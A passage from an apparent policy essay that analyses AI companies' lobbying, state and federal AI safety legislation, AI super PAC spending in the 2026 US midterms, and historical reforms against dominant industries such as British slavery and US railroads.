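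OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent nearly 60% more on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) by POGO, a watchdog group. POGO puts their combined spending at $7.5 million, but its totals are higher than Issue One's, so the growth rate is more useful than the amount. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Meta's total for the first nine months of the year was about $19 million, slightly less than in the same months of 2025.

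The first prediction is right about the direction, at least for the newer companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about ten times as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2023, while Microsoft spent a little less in 2025 than in 2024. But the three companies' spending has grown much more slowly than their wealth. In mid-2025 Anthropic was reportedly earning about $4 billion a year, or $1 billion a quarter (Transformer, *Who really won the moratorium fight?*), and it spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of that year (Axios, 2025). In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was $17 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue*, 2026). Its revenue had risen about seventeenfold in little more than a year, while its quarterly lobbying spending had roughly doubled. Ansolabehere and colleagues found the same puzzle in campaign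 donations.

Lobbying also increased for reasons other than wealth. A company may lobby more because officials are taking more actions that affect it. Nvidia was trying to reverse a ban on selling its best chips to China, which had cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. President Trump relaxed the ban in July 2025 and lifted it in December. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls and military procurement in 2026, when the government was restricting its models and blacklisting its products. Neither campaign had much to do with blocking safeguards for human influence.

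The federal filings also don't cover most of the places where legislators passed AI laws. Several large technology companies have increased their spending on AI lobbying in New York since 2023, and Anthropic first registered to lobby there in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025).

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed in 2021 regulated AI mainly by how people used it, such as to screen job applicants. It barely covered general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add duties for the developers of such models, who would have to assess and reduce risks before anyone had decided what to use the model for.

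That November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules on the models themselves. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Two young companies, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, had argued that the Parliament's rules would stop Europe from catching up with the United States. One of Mistral's advisers, Cédric O, had been France's digital minister until the year before.

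EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act in December 2023 that kept binding rules but applied the strictest only to the most powerful models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. Most open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork. The European Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

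Lobbying clearly weakened the Parliament's version of the AI Act, but the final act was still stronger than the Commission's proposal and what France, Germany and Italy had asked for. Mistral was less than a year old and had hardly any revenue, but it had influence because the French government badly wanted a national AI industry. This was a kind of structural power based on the government's hopes for that industry, and it doesn't fit the idea that companies get their way because AI has made them rich.

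Industry pressure continued after the EU's AI Act passed. In July 2025, a group of European chief executives, including those of Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Transformer quotes a Commission spokesperson's reply that "there is no stop on the clock". The rules on general-purpose models took effect the next month, although the Commission later proposed delaying other parts of the act.

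### California's two bills

The California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to show, under penalty of perjury, that their models were safe enough, and be able to shut them down. A new state agency would have overseen them, and the state's attorney general could have sued a careless developer before anything went wrong.

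OpenAI, Meta, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. In August, Wiener dropped the new agency and the threat of perjury charges, and narrowed the state's power to sue before a disaster. Anthropic had asked for many of these changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, supported it. The legislature passed the bill comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

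Newsom had also asked a group of experts what to do instead. Their report shaped SB 53, Wiener's bill for 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and leave employees free to warn about dangers. A draft from July 2025 would also have required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener removed this requirement. Anthropic endorsed the bill. Industry associations opposed it, and OpenAI urged Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they already followed federal or European rules. Newsom signed the bill exactly a year after his veto.

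SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047. It lets a company release a dangerous model as long as the company publishes its safety policy, follows it and doesn't mislead anyone about the risks. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic now takes in as revenue about every eight minutes. But California had no law of this kind in 2024, and now the largest developers have to report serious incidents to the state.

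The veto of SB 1047 is also the clearest case in these years of companies blocking a safety bill outright. When it happened, OpenAI and Anthropic were together spending less than $3 million a year on federal lobbying. They had much more money by the time SB 53 passed.

### The vote on state laws

Companies that disliked state AI laws could avoid fighting each one if Congress preempted, or overrode, them all. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill by a single vote. The bill would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. The largest technology companies heavily backed this moratorium, according to Minkin. Legis1 notes that Anthropic opposed it.

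Republican governors and state senators had been speaking out against the moratorium, and on a Sunday at the end of June Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz. Under the deal, it would last five years and exempt laws on child safety and on the use of artists' likenesses. That night, the research group LawAI published an analysis suggesting that the exemptions might not work. Advocacy groups sent it to the Senate leadership on Monday, while the conservative activists Steve Bannon and Mike Davis reportedly phoned Blackburn's office. By late Monday, Blackburn had abandoned the deal. Cruz gave up too, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

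The margin makes the result look more decisive than it was. Two days earlier, the compromise had a real chance of passing, and many senators voted to remove the moratorium only after the compromise collapsed. Transformer argues that the vote was more a victory for people who distrust technology companies than for people worried about extreme risks from AI. Blackburn was willing to accept a moratorium that spared the laws she cared about, and Transformer thinks one limited to laws like SB 1047 would probably have passed.

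That guess is impossible to check, but it fits what Culpepper found about quiet politics. Senators paid attention because parents and musicians care about child safety and stolen voices, but few voters could explain what a safety framework for an AI model is. If safeguards for human influence reach Congress without being tied to a popular cause, the 99 to 1 vote may be a poor guide to their chances.

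### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also required developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

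Technology associations and Andreessen Horowitz opposed New York's RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul, who had until the end of the year to decide on the bill, proposed replacing most of its text with that of California's SB 53. After negotiating with the bill's sponsors, she signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The agreed amendments removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They kept the requirement that developers report safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, and created a state office to oversee AI developers.

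The industry therefore removed the only provision that could have stopped a release. But if the governor had got everything in that first proposal, New York's law would have been a copy of SB 53, with no stricter deadline.

### The executive order and paid supporters

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025 to get preemption through Congress, this time in the annual defence bill, and failed. On December 11, Trump signed an executive order instead. The order created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

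Issue One fairly counts the order among the industry's biggest wins, but goes too far in saying that it "imposed a moratorium" on AI regulation. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the administration has to persuade judges that a law is invalid. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order. Six months after that, members of Congress were still drafting a bill to override California's and New York's laws, which would have been unnecessary if the order had already done so. The order also told officials not to target state child-safety laws in the federal legislation they were to propose. It probably discourages some states from legislating, but nobody can count how many bills it has prevented.

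The industry also sought public support. In November 2025, Build American AI announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI law. The group is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a super PAC network whose funders include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Wired later reported that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. The influencers and their followers were real, but the followers had no way to know how many influencers would have said the same thing without being paid.

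In June 2026, the nonprofit admitted that an outside vendor had been running fake Twitter accounts for it. It called them "parody meme accounts". Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that one posed as an anti-AI activist and posted violent rhetoric. OpenAI said it didn't direct Leading the Future and that groups campaigning on AI should not fake grassroots support.

None of this has clearly changed a vote. Groups on the other side also pay for advertising. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter AI rules, ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Representative Lori Trahan not to support a ban on state AI laws. Still, an industry that pays people to support it may have few unpaid supporters.

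### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published their 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act anyway on June 4, 2026. For three years, it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, as well as a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data.

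Unlike the 2025 moratorium, which offered nothing in return for preemption, this draft would add substantial requirements for large AI developers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they judge and manage catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day. They would also have to hire independent, government-licensed auditors to check whether they follow their own safety policies and whether those policies are good enough. Transformer considers this audit requirement stronger than any state law. However, the June text gave nobody the power to make a company follow the auditors' advice.

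Safety groups split over whether this was a good deal. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" because states could no longer add to their laws as new harms appeared. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argued that the federal government needs to start building the capacity to oversee AI, and that waiting for a better Congress would lose time. Leicht's case resembles the closing-window argument, but that argument can also support Carson, since three years is a long time to stop states from acting if AI companies will be much more powerful by the end of it.

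House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Transformer reports that Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a success before the midterm elections, and that some senior Republicans thought the preemption too narrow.

On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a smaller bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It keeps the audits, incident reports and risk assessments, and is meant to replace differing state rules with national standards. It had five original cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The bill has not become law and will lapse if Congress doesn't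 pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Has blocking become easier?

The second prediction has done badly so far for legislation. Companies helped defeat SB 1047 in 2024, when they were spending relatively little. As they spent more, California, New York and Illinois passed safety laws that parts of the industry opposed, and Congress repeatedly failed to override them. Supporters of federal preemption also seem to have had to offer more in exchange for it, from nothing in 2025 to a system of licensed auditors in 2026.

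The inertia that Baumgartner and colleagues found in Washington partly explains this. It worked against the companies because preemption would change the status quo. Inertia has also kept Congress from passing any binding law on the safety of frontier models. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, according to POGO, about half of them meant to reduce harms. If companies want Congress to do nothing, they already had that in 2023, so their success rate could not rise.

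It is hard to tell how much of the legislative inaction is due to industry lobbying. The Kids Online Safety Act passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024 but died in the House, and a vice president at Issue One told Minkin that the reason was "simple: money". But money wasn't the only obstacle, since some House Republicans and civil liberties groups feared that the bill would lead to censorship.

The third prediction is half right. Nearly every proposal got weaker on its way to becoming law, and companies tended to remove the provisions that would have let a government stop them from doing something. Duties to publish and report mostly survived. But the laws have not become steadily weaker each year. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is stricter than California's. Illinois's SB 315, which its legislature passed in 2026, requires the kind of independent audits that Wiener had to drop from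 SB 53 a year earlier.

That sequence is the best evidence that a weakened law, though a loss, can make stricter laws easier to pass later. SB 53 gave other states a text to copy, and once companies had written safety policies for California, they had a harder time arguing that an auditor would have nothing to check. Incident reports could also give legislators evidence for stricter rules. But a weak law could also become the permanent standard. Hochul used SB 53 to justify weakening the RAISE Act, and the Obernolte–Trahan draft would have stopped states from going further for three years.

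The companies might have won more of these fights if they had agreed with each other. Anthropic supported state safety laws and opposed the moratorium, and it now spends more on federal lobbying than OpenAI does, so part of the rise in spending comes from companies lobbying against each other. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI therefore slightly overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". When one leading developer has endorsed a bill, a governor who signs it can also dismiss the claim that it would destroy the industry. This division may not extend to safeguards that would take money or control from every developer. A token tax would test it much more than a requirement to publish a safety policy, which required little change from Anthropic because it already had one.

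## AI money in the 2026 US elections

Besides lobbying legislators, AI companies and their investors can try to influence who gets elected. They first did this on a large scale in the 2026 congressional elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). That total excludes state elections, although states have passed most US AI laws.

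The argument that safeguards must come before AI-empowered actors can block them would be much stronger if spending like this reliably decided elections, because AI firms will soon be able to spend far more.

### A strategy copied from crypto

The largest AI network, Leading the Future, follows a model that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024 through a super PAC called Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how the group builds up a huge fund, spends it against candidates who want rules its donors dislike, and gives money to allies and possible allies in both parties. Fairshake targeted Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost in 2024. It took credit for his defeat almost at once, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

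The strategy depends on frightening politicians the group never attacks. Spending $8 million against each member of Congress would take over $4 billion. But if a few well-known defeats persuade the other members to avoid the subject, the group gets most of the benefit for a small fraction of that.

An unpopular industry can influence an election without drawing attention to its aims, because its ads don't have to mention the industry. Before a Texas primary in March, Leading the Future's Republican arm spent about $372,000 on an ad that called Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior", and Gober won the nomination. The ad did not explicitly mention AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A critic quoted by Common Dreams says that crypto groups beat Brown the same way, with ads on unrelated subjects.

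### The two networks

The political network Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. By April 2026 the network and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The network wants light regulation and a single national standard that preempts state laws. It spends through Think Big in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones.

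Public First launched a few months later to counter it, and also has an arm for each party. It wants stronger safeguards and opposes freezing state laws unless adequate federal rules replace them. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February, as WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) reports. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections, though the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million. (A gift for other purposes can still free up money for campaigns.)

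The two networks' policy positions are closer than their ads suggest. Both accept some regulation, including protections for children online, and they disagree most about preemption. The Nation (2026) complains that both oppose candidates who promise to take on the AI lobby. In North Carolina, for example, Public First's Democratic arm spent over $1.6 million in the last week of a primary to help Representative Valerie Foushee against a more left-wing challenger, Nida Allam.

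It isn't clear whether AI safety groups or their opponents spent more. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that safety groups had spent nearly $28 million by late June and their opponents $22 million. In late October, Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reported $21 million from groups sceptical of AI and $29 million from its boosters. The later total for the safety side is lower, but cumulative spending can't fall, so Rogelberg and Rouhandeh must have classified some groups differently.

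Either way, reformers had tens of millions of dollars behind them. This is unusual, and it happened partly because one leading developer wants some regulation.

### The Manhattan primary

Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, ran for an open seat in New York's 12th District. The district is so Democratic that the party's primary in June practically decides who represents it. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing Bores, and safety groups spent considerably more supporting him.

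Published totals for AI money in this race range from $21 million to $29 million, mainly because they include different groups:

- Sledge counts only the two networks and gets $21.3 million. That fits the roughly $13 million that NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* gives for Public First.
- Sataua puts Public First at about $15 million, which would bring the two networks to $23 million.
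- Rogelberg includes other safety groups and gets $19 million for Bores and $8 million against, or $27 million in all.
- WYSU counts AI and technology groups together and gets more than $29 million. This includes $3.3 million from a super PAC that the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen set up to support Bores.

Outside spending of every kind came to more than $40 million.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also campaigned on AI safety, so his win was hardly a victory for light regulation. On election night he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had endorsed none of Bores's rivals. Gizmodo suggests this may be because the main ones didn't share its views on regulation either.

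The attack ads may not have caused Bores's defeat. Lasher was the favourite, had the retiring congressman's support, and benefited from $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. In March, after nearly $2 million of attack ads, a poll put Bores one point ahead of Lasher, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*. The poll came from Public First's own nonprofit, so it deserves some suspicion. WYSU's report suggests all the spending mainly made Bores better known.

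Leading the Future may still have gained something from the $8 million it spent. Bores and Lasher had backed the same law, but the network attacked only Bores, who had led the push for the law. A legislator who wants such a law but not the attack ads could reasonably co-sponsor the next bill and let a colleague write it, and if enough legislators do this, nobody will write it. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these campaigns are partly meant to send a signal to other politicians.

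Public First was sending the opposite signal, that anyone who leads on AI regulation can expect help. More money was spent helping Bores than opposing him, so other legislators may conclude that they can bear the risk. Some politicians have also used the attacks to their advantage. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won a state Senate contest after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and publicly criticising AI super PAC money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

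### November

The networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, much of it on competitive races, but then became more cautious. Sledge found that by late October, only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

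The South Carolina spending was $4.8 million in support of Senator Darline Graham, a Republican (White's count is $4.1 million). Graham had said in a debate that "we need to build data centers". Her Democratic challenger, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. A group supporting Democrats also used the money against Graham, telling voters in an ad that data centres were bankrolling her campaign. Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7%.

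Graham's defeat fits a wider pattern that has more to do with party than with AI. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (Sataua and White, 2026) lists the following results among the prominent races. Some of the money dates from the primaries.

| Candidate | Race | AI money from | $ millions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darline Graham (R) | South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a pro-data-centre group | 4.8 | Lost |
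| Aaron Flint (R) | Montana 1st | Leading the Future | 0.6 | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future | 0.5 | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz (D) | Florida 25th | Leading the Future | 0.3 | Won |
| Rhett Marques (R) | Alabama 2nd | Public First | 1.0 | Lost |
| Scott Singer (R) | Florida 25th | Public First | 0.9 | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts (R) | Nebraska Senate | Public First | 0.3 | Won |
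| Manny Rutinel (D) | Colorado 8th | Public First, against Rutinel's opponent | 0.6 | Won |

Both Democrats won and five of the six Republicans lost, regardless of which network had backed them. In Florida's 25th District, Public First outspent Leading the Future by more than three to one, but its candidate lost.

Democrats did well almost everywhere. Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, notes that the country voted just over four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. In South Carolina, Andrews was level with Graham in a poll published six days before the election and won by 4.4 points, which is in line with that shift and needs no special explanation. Data centres might help explain why a Democrat was level there at all, but Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, Kansas and Iowa. Other large donors did no better. Elon Musk spent an estimated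 $474 million trying to keep Congress Republican, according to The Fulcrum's *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026).

The crypto industry's experience in Ohio is a useful comparison. When Sherrod Brown ran for the Senate again in 2026, crypto groups spent $64 million to defeat him, the most they have ever spent on one race, and he still won. Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, had claimed credit for ending his career in 2024, but he may have lost then because Republicans did well that year.

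### Two readings of the results

Fairshake told an industry newsletter that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White shows that this rate means little. By a slightly different count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group can raise its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who would win anyway.

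Reports often combine crypto and AI spending, which makes AI spending look larger and more reckless than it was. White's $250 million total for the two industries includes about $170 million from crypto. White also finds that nearly three-quarters of the combined money went to competitive races, but this is largely because of crypto's spending in Ohio.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though most of the Republicans it backed also lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes Democratic victories partly to voters' anger about data centres. After the New York primary, Kovacevich said it was too early to call either network's strategy a success or a failure.

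Access to politicians is a better defence of the industry's spending than its win rate. A donation to a safe candidate doesn't change who wins, but it may make the winner more willing to meet the donor. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, congressional offices gave donors more access to senior people, and a member with a safe seat may stay in Congress for decades. Election results can't show whether the industry gained this access, or how many politicians dropped an AI bill, or never thought of writing one, because of what happened to Bores.

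Some politicians weren't deterred. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed campaigned for an independent agency with the power to police AI companies, and won a Senate seat even though a conservative AI group had spent just over $1 million supporting the other candidate. White argues that the super PACs' influence in Congress rests largely on lawmakers' fear, and that lawmakers now have less to fear. That seems right for 2027, but the fear may return if the candidates these groups support do well in the next election, since the groups will presumably take credit for that too.

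### Votes on data centres

People in ten states also voted directly on data centres, in 41 local ballot measures, and the industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some Ohio towns banned data centres outright, and others banned those using more than 25 megawatts. Several measures elsewhere were only advisory, including one in Joliet, Illinois, where nearly 80% voted against data centres (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*).

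These votes overstate how united the country is, because a town is more likely to hold one if people there are already angry. But Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose building data centres in their own area.

It is less clear that voters care about AI in general. In a survey of more than 6,000 people earlier in 2026, AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues. However, over half of voters polled after the election called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote. Interest probably rose over the year, but people also tend to say an issue matters when a pollster asks about it by name.

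The measures are evidence that voters have leverage over AI companies that doesn't depend on anyone's job. The companies need land, water and electricity, and local voters can refuse to let them build. A single refusal has little effect because a company can go to another town, but refusals would affect companies more if they spread to whole states. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres.

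However, people were mostly voting about electricity demand, water, noise and land. A company could meet many of these objections by paying for its own power plant and moving somewhere remote, without giving anyone more say over what the AI does. Safeguards for human influence would need some of the same anger to extend to issues that are much harder to see in daily life.

### What the new Congress can do

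Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and plan many AI bills. According to *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, they want to protect consumers from electricity costs linked to data centres, require independent testing of advanced AI systems, and clarify when AI companies are liable for harm. Representative Lori Trahan is preparing bills on testing and liability. Chuck Schumer, who is likely to lead the Senate, has made electricity costs a priority.

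President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory AI rules and can veto any of these bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to reach the president. A bill that Trump strongly opposes may have to wait until the next president takes office in January 2029.

Congress could get around a veto in three ways. Democrats could put AI rules into a bill that has to pass every year, such as one that funds the government, so that Trump would have to reject the whole bill to stop them. Republicans tried to pass preemption this way in 2025 and failed. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, thinks a crisis could also build enough support to overcome the president's opposition. Finally, Congress could pass a bill mild enough for Trump to sign. Londono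 (2026) welcomes this prospect in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* and argues that the threat of a veto should lead Congress to light rules that address the main concerns.

Democrats can do some things without the president. Committee chairs can call AI executives to testify under oath, as Representative Greg Casar has proposed, and demand company records. Hearings could keep voters interested and give legislators information they currently have to get from the companies, though they wouldn't directly restrain anyone. Democrats can also keep the laws in California, New York and Illinois in force by declining to pass preemption. For the next two years, the election will probably do more to protect existing state laws than to produce new federal ones.

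### Did the industry's power to block laws grow?

The AI industry's election spending has grown greatly from almost nothing a few years ago. There is only weak evidence that this spending gave the industry any power to block laws, and in South Carolina it seems to have helped the other side. Leading the Future set out to make an example of Bores, but the winner was Lasher, who wants much the same laws. The group then spent very little on the contests that decided control of Congress, and it would probably have spent more if it had expected voters to respond well to its help.

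This counts against the simplest version of the closing-window argument, in which the chance of reform falls steadily as AI firms get richer. The firms got much richer between 2024 and 2026, but their opponents got stronger too. However, the evidence comes from a single election in a very good year for Democrats, and the companies have spent only a small fraction of what they could. They may also learn to spend more effectively, for instance by attacking politicians on unrelated issues, where the companies' unpopularity matters less.

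They also don't need to win many elections to block a federal law. Under the Senate's 60-vote rule, 41 senators can stop most bills, and a president with the support of 34 senators can stop almost any bill. Spending on safe seats is therefore a sensible way to keep the support of 41 senators, even though it doesn't affect competitive races.

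## Past reforms passed against dominant industries

Slave owners, railroads, electricity companies and cigarette makers all had enough allies in the legislature to delay reform for years, but all of them eventually lost. The strong form of the closing-window argument holds that safeguards for human influence will become impossible to enact. For that to be true, AI firms must differ from these industries in some relevant way.

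The table compares four reforms that passed with one that failed. The starting dates are debatable because people had complained about most of these industries earlier.

| Target of reform | Early challenge | Law | Years taken | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery in British colonies | 1787, campaign against the slave trade begins | 1833 | 46 | Slavery still banned |
| US railroads | 1874, first votes in the House | 1887, strengthened in 1906 | 13, then 19 more | Largely deregulated in 1980 |
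| US utility holding companies | 1928, federal inquiry begins | 1935 | 7 | Repealed in 2005 |
| US tobacco | 1964, Surgeon General's report | 2009 | 45 | Still in force |
| US carbon emissions | 1990, first report of the UN climate panel | None | 36 so far | No national cap |

### Slavery in the British Empire

Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 but not slavery itself. When Thomas Fowell Buxton asked the House of Commons to abolish slavery gradually in 1823, he faced dozens of MPs with money in the colonies. As Taylor (2020) describes in *The West India Interest and the Parliamentary Defence of Slavery, 1823-33*, they included a former governor of the Bank of England and the government's own chief whip, who knew the weaknesses and family connections of other MPs. George Canning, who led the Commons, blocked Buxton's proposal with resolutions that promised progress but required nothing.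 A year later the government ordered better treatment of enslaved people in Trinidad, using measures the planters had written.

The lobby's position weakened after 1829, when the Tory government split over the rights of Catholics. The Whigs who replaced it were friendlier to abolition but more interested in reforming Parliament. At Christmas 1831, 60,000 enslaved people in Jamaica rose up, and ministers began to fear losing the Caribbean to civil war. The slave owners lost dozens of allies when the Reform Act of 1832 abolished many "rotten boroughs", seats with so few voters that a patron could control them. Campaigners got hundreds of candidates to pledge support for emancipation, and the Commons that met in 1833 was the first with a majority for it.

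The revolts may have worked partly by making slavery a bad investment. Leon-Ablan (2024) found in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* that MPs were more likely to vote for abolition if more of their constituents owned slaves in colonies where slaves had revolted. The effect accounts for 37 to 43 votes in a sample of 192 constituencies. After a large revolt in Jamaica, slave prices and exports fell and spending on security rose. Changes like these gave owners a reason to want the government to buy their slaves. The paper is an unfinished draft and has no direct evidence of what owners asked of their MPs, but petitions for abolition rose more in constituencies with more of these owners the year after a revolt.

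The owners got very good terms. Abolitionists had accepted by 1823 that they would have to pay, and in 1825 they put the price at about £33.6 million. The final sum was £20 million, around 5% of Britain's GDP according to Leon-Ablan and 40% of the government's budget according to Quartz. The freed people got none of it. Parliament also made them work for their former owners without pay for up to six more years, as Anson and Bennett (2022) note in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*. (The government had first proposed twelve.)

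Anson and Bennett also traced £3.4 million of the compensation paid in government stock. By 1844 the recipients had sold almost all of it. Owners who had taken and spent the money had little left to lobby for, which probably helped the law last. Parliament didn't repeal the 1833 Act until 1998, when human rights law took over the ban (Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, 2021).

### Railroads

By one measure, US railroads dominated their economy more than technology companies do now. They made up 63% of the value of the US stock market in 1900, according to Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*. Technology companies made up 37% at the end of 2024, Fortune (2026) reports. The AI companies may yet come close. In May 2026 Bank of America calculated that ten big AI-related companies would make up 47% to 48% of the S&P 500 index if SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic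 joined them. In Trustnet's *AI mega-IPOs could push US market concentration past every bubble*, the only greater concentration on record is that of the railroads in the 1880s. (The bank's group includes Apple and Tesla, so it is a generous definition of an AI company.)

Many towns had only one railroad, which could charge farmers what it liked while giving secret discounts to large shippers. In the 1870s, state legislatures under the influence of the Grangers, a farmers' movement, began to regulate rates. The National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* calls the states' regulatory commissions ineffective and even corrupt, and in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that only Congress could regulate traffic between states. The next year Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal body to regulate an industry.

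Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, think Congress was going to pass some law even without the court's ruling. Three months before the ruling, the House had voted 134 to 104 for a strict bill over a milder one. Members from the former Confederate states voted 57 to 4 for the strict bill, and without them it would have lost 100 to 77. Poole and Rosenthal also found that support for regulation was unstable before 1884 and only gradually became a coalition that held together from one vote to the next.

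Farmers had help from merchants and western manufacturers, who wanted cheaper and fairer railroad rates. Maggor (2024) argues in *Escaping the Periphery* that rate regulation was an industrial policy that made the country's biggest companies serve the growth of smaller ones. Some railroad managers also supported a federal law, and the historian Gabriel Kolko later argued that the industry had wanted one all along.

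The railroads' main concession was to accept a law that hardly worked. Its terms contradicted each other, and the Supreme Court then took away most of the commission's power. By the end of the 1890s, the commission did little more than collect statistics and make companies publish their prices, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism. But it still existed when the railroads raised rates and angered their customers again. President Theodore Roosevelt backed a bill to let the commission set maximum rates. The railroads' allies in the Senate added many amendments, but none changed the bill fundamentally, according to the National Archives' *Hepburn Rate Bill*. The bill became law in June 1906.

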